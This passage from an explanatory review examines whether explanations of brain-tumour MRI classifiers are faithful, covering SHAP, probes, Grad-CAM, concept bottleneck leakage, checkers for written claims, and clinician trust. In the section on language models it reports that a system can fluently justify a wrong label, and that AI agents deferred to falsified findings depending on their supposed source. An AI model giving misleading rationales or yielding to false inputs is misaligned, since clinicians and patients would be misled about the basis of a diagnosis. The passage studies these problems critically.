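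Researchers may still be able to rank groups of features. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives an example in which two features can't be put in order but both clearly rank above a third. For a brain tumour classifier, researchers could similarly report that two ADC features matter more than the FLAIR ratio without saying which of the two matters most.

Averaging SHAP values over many retrained models also makes rankings more stable. Caraker and colleagues found that averaging over 25 or more models reduced reversals to below 1%, with exact duplicates reported as ties. In the ADC example, averaging the first two models gives values of 1 and 1. These values don't describe either model, so they would be an unfaithful explanation if the hospital used only one of them. They would be faithful if the hospital used the average of the two models' scores, because the SHAP values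 of averaged scores are the average of the models' SHAP values.

None of these methods removes a confounder that is present in all the training data. If most lymphoma images in every resample come from one scanner, background brightness could rank first in all 25 models, with a very narrow rank interval.

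## Using named features to explain deep networks and written reports

A deep network that classifies brain tumours from images takes voxels as input, not measurements such as ADC or the enhancement ratio. SHAP can therefore divide the network's output among voxels or regions, but it can't attribute any of it to "low ADC". To offer ADC as a reason, a developer has to measure it separately and then link it to the network. Whether the reason is faithful depends on the kind of link the developer finds.

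### Correlation, readability and use

The easiest link to find between a feature and the network's output is a correlation, but this is weak evidence that the network uses the feature. The output of any accurate classifier correlates with every feature that differs between the tumour types. If a classifier identified every tumour in Geng and colleagues' study correctly, its output would have a correlation with ADC of about 0.59 in absolute value, even if it had used only the tumour's position and had never received a diffusion image.

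A feature is readable if a simple model, called a probe, can predict it from the numbers in one of the network's internal layers. Readability is stronger evidence, because it shows that the information is inside the network, but the network may not use it. Suppose an internal layer holds two numbers for each tumour, its ADC and how evenly it enhances, and the network doubles the second number to get its lymphoma score. A probe can read the ADC perfectly, and the ADC correlates with the score because lymphomas tend to have both a low ADC and even enhancement. But changing the ADC alone would not change the score.

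Asare's background test shows a similar gap in real networks. Asare used simple models to probe networks not yet trained on brain tumours, and these models recognised tumour types from the background. After the networks were trained on brain tumours, removing the background lowered their accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

Reading features from a network's internal layers is still useful for finding possible problems. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes how to search these layers for signs of artefacts, such as plasters and pen marks in photographs of skin. Developers can then test whether the network relies on them.

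That test requires an intervention, which is the only way to show that the network uses the feature. Someone alters the feature, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes.

### Changing enhancement or ADC in the image

Take the tumour from the earlier enhancement example, with an average signal of 400 before contrast and 600 after it. Multiplying every tumour voxel in the second image by 5/6 lowers the average to 500 and the enhancement ratio from 0.50 to 0.25. The researcher then runs the finished network again:

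effect = score for the altered images − score for the original images

Changing the ratio in several small steps is more informative than changing it in one large step. A steady change in the score is better evidence that the classifier uses the ratio than a sudden jump, which could be a reaction to a strange image. Probabilities near 0 or 1 can also hide an effect. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is small in probability but cuts the odds from 99:1 to about 32:1.

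If the network receives both the ADC map and the diffusion-weighted image, a researcher who changes the ADC has to alter both, because changing only the map would make the two images inconsistent. To raise the ADC by 0.20 × 10⁻³ mm²/s, the researcher adds that amount to the map and multiplies the diffusion-weighted signal by exp(−0.20), or 0.82, at b = 1,000 s/mm².

It is hard to change only one property. Multiplying by 5/6 also shrinks the differences between tumour voxels by a sixth, which smooths the texture. Subtracting 100 from every voxel would preserve those differences, so comparing the two edits can help separate the effect of brightness from that of texture. If the program z-scores the image after the edit, the values of healthy tissue will shift too. The unaltered T2 and FLAIR images may also contain signs of the original enhancement, as Ruffle and colleagues' results suggest.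 Making the same edit to an equal-sized patch of healthy brain is a useful control because it shows how much the network's output changes after any disturbance.

Generative models can redraw an image without leaving a hard edge around the tumour, but they have other problems. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) judges altered brain scans by whether the classifier changes its label and whether the image stays similar to the original. An image can meet both criteria without a change in any property a doctor could name. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which adds and removes tumours in brain scans, notes that some editing methods make images less realistic or alter more than the tumour. *TACE* (2024) confines the changes to the tumour region, but brightness, texture and shape can still change together.

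*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) comes closer to altering a named measurement. Its method enlarges the brain's fluid-filled ventricles to a chosen volume and aims to leave everything else unchanged. In a separate test on photographs of faces, one of its models produced similar pictures from many different originals, and two standard quality checks did not detect the fault. If a tumour generator failed the same way, the measured effect of enhancement would reflect the repeated image instead of the patients.

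*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gives the tumour region the contrast pattern of a different MRI sequence and leaves the surrounding brain unchanged. It uses these deliberately unrealistic images to test whether vision-language models notice the conflict, not to test tumour classification. Smaller, more realistic edits of the same kind could test whether a tumour classifier uses enhancement.

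### What heat maps can show

Grad-CAM is the usual way to make a heat map for a deep network. The last convolutional layer of the network produces many small grids of numbers, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. For each grid A_k, software calculates how much the score for the chosen tumour type would rise if the numbers in the grid rose, and averages this over all positions to get a weight w_k. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

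map = max(0, Σ w_k × A_k)

The resulting map is coarse. In *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), it has 8 × 8 cells, which software stretches to cover a 299 × 299 pixel image. Each cell covers about 1.6% of the image, which is also the average size of the tumours in Asare's heat-map comparison, so a smooth red patch over a tumour of that size may come from a single number.

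A heat map shows where the network responded, not which property it responded to. Heat on the rim of a tumour could come from strong enhancement, a sharp edge, a fine texture or simply the tumour's position. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) takes heat on a meningioma near the skull as a sign that the model learns "shape- and boundary-driven features rather than global texture patterns", but a model that used only texture inside the meningioma could produce the same map.

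Combining methods doesn't remove this limit. McGonagle, Farrelly and Curran (2026), in *Explainable AI*, applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and a third method to a tumour detector with 91% accuracy. SHAP and the third method added finer detail, down to single pixels, but they didn't show whether a pixel was important for its brightness or for its contrast with its neighbours.

Heat maps also leave out any input that isn't an image. The best model in *A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas* (Al-Quraishi, Zaboon and colleagues, 2026) combined MRI with clinical information, but the paper's Grad-CAM maps can't show how much the clinical information contributed to a prediction.

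A map may not depend on what the network has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a standard check that replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the deepest. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows general image structure, such as edges, rather than the reason for the label.

Asare ran this check on brain tumour networks. Randomising the deeper layers reduced the correlation with the original maps to 0.19 or lower, so the maps did depend on the learned weights. When only the final layer was randomised, two of the networks still produced maps that correlated with the originals at 0.55 and 0.43. The final layer turns the network's internal patterns into a label, so part of those maps probably had little to do with the tumour type.

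A map can pass the check and still be inaccurate. The share of heat inside the tumour in Grad-CAM-type maps ranged from 0.25 to about 6 times what chance would give. Adding a little random noise to the image also changed one network's maps considerably. Its maps before and after had a correlation of 0.59, compared with at least 0.85 for most of the others.

Asare also used a perturbation method, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. For the combined output of the networks, the most important spot was inside the tumour in only 7.5% of images. Since this method measures changes in the output directly, the networks may have relied on areas outside the tumour. But they may also have reacted to the covering patch itself, which is unnatural in an image.

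Chatterjee, Yassin and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models*, tried to build the heat map into the decision. Their networks calculate a value for each of several patterns at every position, keep the highest value of each pattern and combine those values into a label. To draw the map, the software skips the second step and combines the values at each position. The best model had an F1 score of 0.93, and the outlines made from the maps overlapped fairly well with the true tumours (median score 0.73 out of 1).

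The map can still be inconsistent with the network's decision. Suppose one pattern counts for glioma and another counts equally against it, and each reaches a value of 3 at a different position. The glioma score is 3 − 3 = 0, but the software sets the negative value to zero, so the map shows only a bright spot of 3 where the first pattern is. A doctor would see strong evidence for glioma even though the evidence cancels out in the score.

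### Models that decide through named features

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make the named features part of the calculation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two models in a row. The first turns the image into scores for named features, or concepts, and the second turns those scores into a label:

image → concept scores → label

If the second model receives only these scores, a doctor can see every score behind the label and correct any that are wrong. But the scores can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young".

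The same could happen with a brain tumour. Suppose the concept is "enhances evenly", and the first model gives 0.92 to evenly enhancing lymphomas and 0.88 to evenly enhancing glioblastomas. Both scores round to "yes", and a radiologist would agree with both, but the second model can still separate the tumours with a cut-off at 0.90. The stated reason would be the same for both tumours, while the real reason, perhaps the tumour's position, would appear only as a small difference between the scores. Passing only "yes" or "no" to the second model would prevent this particular problem.

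Some models also let image information reach the label without passing through the concepts, by routes that *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls bypasses. The concept scores shown next to the label then explain little about how the model chose it.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. One test for it shuffles the concept labels so that they no longer match the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a study of ordinary photographs, one existing type of model leaked strongly because its second stage could use class information contained in the exact concept scores.

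Other tests compare how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label with how much the true concepts do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested such a measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the algorithm used to calculate it. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the least leakage scored 0.002, against 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, but only because it ignored its concepts and predicted the label from the image. Researchers therefore also have to test whether a model uses its concepts.

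*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) does both kinds of work on glioblastoma, but its model classifies response to treatment rather than tumour type. The model estimates the tumour's size on two scans of the same patient and uses fixed formulas to calculate the percentage change. A final network then classifies the result as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progression. The data were 361 pairs of scans from a public collection of 91 patients.

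TRACE's average F1 across the four classes was 0.48, while an existing model that predicts the response directly had reached 0.62 on the same collection. Applying the standard clinical thresholds to the true measurements scored only 0.35, so the measurements alone didn't determine the doctors' labels. TRACE may have beaten the thresholds by combining the measurements better, or because its final network received extra information. That network takes a list of numbers for each tumour size, and Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these may carry more than the size itself.

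Tarek and colleagues also tested whether the classifier used each concept by switching the concept from a low to a high value and measuring how far the predicted probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentage change in non-enhancing tumour had the largest effect, at 0.20, while the absolute changes in size had no effect. An explanation that cited an absolute change would therefore have been unfaithful to the classifier, even if it sounded sensible. The time between scans also had an effect, which they attribute to a pattern in the data set.

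Correcting the concepts could improve the predictions or make them worse. In one patient whose tumour had progressed, the model predicted a complete response, and correcting two volumes fixed the error. But when the team corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts, average performance fell below that of the uncorrected model, because the corrected and uncorrected values could contradict each other. Corrections helped when the team started with the most beneficial ones, but it identified those using the true labels, which a doctor wouldn't have.

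### Language models that write the reasons

A language model can turn measurements into sentences that read like a radiologist's report. In *XMorph*, a separate classifier chooses between glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour, with an accuracy of 96%. The system then gives OpenAI's language model GPT-5 the label, the classifier's confidence and the features with the largest SHAP values, with instructions to explain the classification as an expert in brain tumours and not to invent a clinical history.

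GPT-5 therefore has to justify a label it has already received, without deciding whether the label is right, and it could justify a wrong label just as fluently. Some of the classifier's inputs also come from a deep network and have no medical meaning. If one of those has the largest SHAP value, no clinical description of it would be accurate. The heat map beside the text comes from that deep network, not from the classifier that chose the label.

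One tumour labelled meningioma in the paper lies deep and doesn't touch the skull, which usually counts against that diagnosis. The label could still be right, since some meningiomas grow from the membrane between the two halves of the brain, and a single slice can miss the place where a tumour touches a membrane. A good explanation would still mention the depth as evidence against the label. The paper includes GPT-5's explanations for a pituitary tumour and a glioma, but not for this meningioma.

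The three sample cases also rank the tumour types by edge irregularity differently from the full data. Across all the tumours, meningiomas have the most regular edges, with an average irregularity of 0.122, compared with 0.144 for pituitary tumours and 0.180 for gliomas. In the sample cases, irregularity rises from pituitary tumour (0.142) to meningioma (0.157) to glioma (0.253), which the paper describes as a clear progression. If the values are normally distributed, irregularity separates gliomas from pituitary tumours with an AUC of only about 0.62, so a sentence that gave an irregular edge as the reason for "glioma" would sound much more convincing than the evidence justifies.

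*XMorph* reports no test of its written explanations, such as changing a measurement to see whether the explanation changes or asking doctors to judge the text.

*Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* gives the language model a larger role. Software records a glioma's volumes, location, shape, T2-FLAIR mismatch and other measurements in a file, and GPT-5 uses the file to decide whether the tumour has an IDH mutation and briefly explain why. GPT-5 had no training examples for this task. It was right in 92% of 1,427 patients from six public collections, although always answering "no mutation" would have been right in 79%.

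The team also removed groups of features from the file. The table gives the share of each tumour type that GPT-5 labelled correctly.

| Contents of the file | IDH-mutant astrocytoma | Oligodendroglioma | Glioblastoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imaging features | 84% | 80% | 87% |
| Without volumes | 83% | 85% | 44% |
| Without T2-FLAIR mismatch | 92% | 92% | 69% |
| Without shape | 81% | 69% | 96% |
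| All imaging features plus age and sex | 85% | 74% | 95% |

These are interventions, so they show that GPT-5's answers depended on the volumes and the mismatch features. Removing the mismatch features helped with both IDH-mutant types and hurt with glioblastoma, possibly because GPT-5 treated the absence of the mismatch sign as evidence against a mutation, although most IDH-mutant tumours lack the sign.

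Age and sex mattered more than the paper suggests. Based on its table, overall accuracy was about 86% with imaging features alone and 92% with age and sex added. An explanation that mentioned only the imaging features could therefore leave out the information that decided the label.

Removing a measurement doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to a wrong one. The team didn't put false values in the file or score the written reasons, and they list robustness to the choice of measurement software as future work. A direct test would be to change one value, such as the mismatch ratio, and run GPT-5 again. If the text repeated the false value, it would match the file but be wrong about the patient. If the text stayed the same, the stated reason probably had little to do with the measurement. The most useful response would be a warning that the value conflicts with the rest of the file.

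In a related mammography test, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings after they had stated an opinion. It found that whether the agents deferred to a finding depended on who had supposedly supplied it. How a language model treats a measurement may therefore depend on more than whether the measurement is correct.

### Checking written claims against stored measurements

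Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Reasoning*, built a program that checks each claim in an explanation against the patient's measurements. They used 1,728 features per patient, one for each combination of four types of MRI image, three parts of the tumour and 144 formulas. Each value counts as low, moderate or high relative to the values from 611 patients with glioblastoma at one US centre. They then applied the same cut-offs to 331 patients from a separate group of hospitals. The underlying model predicted whether the MGMT gene was silenced in the tumour, which affects the response to temozolomide, so the study did not test the classification of tumour type.

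Every claim has to cite a stored record. If the text describes a feature as "high" in the enhancing tumour, a program uses fixed rules to check whether the record gives the same feature, tumour region, image type and level. It also rejects claims that a feature causes the gene change. In 6,620 test claims, three-quarters of which contained one to three deliberate errors, the program found every error and raised no false alarms. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also converted 72 claims from 24 short texts into the required format without a mistake, but the researchers had written those texts themselves in a regular style.

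The checker would not detect a wrong measurement. The researchers put errors in the claims but not in the stored values. If a badly drawn outline gave the wrong tumour volume, the record and the text would both contain that volume, and the checker would flag no error.

The checker would not detect a useless model either. In one experiment, Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova reduced the AUC of simulated predictions from 0.90 to 0.50, and the checker's results remained perfect. Their real model had an AUC of only 0.54 in the second group of patients. They state that they tested whether the text matches the records, not whether the prediction is true.

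The comparison between the two groups shows that a claim can pass the check and mean almost nothing. The researchers recalculated the limits for low, moderate and high from the second group and counted how often a patient's category stayed the same. The median agreement was 92% for shape features but only 25% for brightness features. For a typical brightness feature, the two groups' values didn't overlap, so every patient in the second group fell into the same extreme category. Agreement was 25% because the group's own limits, by definition, put a quarter of its patients in that category. "Low brightness" would correctly describe every patient's record without distinguishing between patients. Brightness features nevertheless made up 22% of the evidence that the system cited most prominently.

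### Whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Some received predictions from deliberately biased models, with or without heat maps that could have revealed the bias. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and the heat maps didn't reliably prevent this.

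Wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Dratsch's group in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

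An explanation can also make doctors reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a cancer that the program identified correctly after eight readers had called it benign. Seven of the eight thought the heat map highlighted the wrong area, and seven kept their original diagnosis. The researchers chose this single case as an example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

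The same system also uses named descriptors of the lump, and the readers could change those they thought were wrong and run the program again. A heat map doesn't let a doctor correct the program in this way. But the readers sometimes disagreed about the descriptors, so a correction may not be an improvement.

In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists wanted explanations that focus on clinically relevant features and combine heat maps with written reasons. Senior radiologists were particularly worried about bias in the training data. The explanations radiologists asked for may not help them find errors, because a system like *XMorph* can supply both a heat map and a clinical-sounding reason for a wrong label.

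An experiment with brain tumours would need to include both correct and incorrect labels, because making doctors more suspicious is not enough. Suppose a program labels 80 of 100 tumours correctly, and an unconvincing heat map leads doctors to reject half of all its labels. They would catch 10 of the 20 errors but also discard 40 correct answers. The experiment should also include correct labels with false measurements, to test whether doctors check the reason given. A radiologist can check a statement such as "the ADC is 0.80" by measuring the tumour again on the ADC map, but there is no such quick check for a texture feature or a highlighted area on a heat map.
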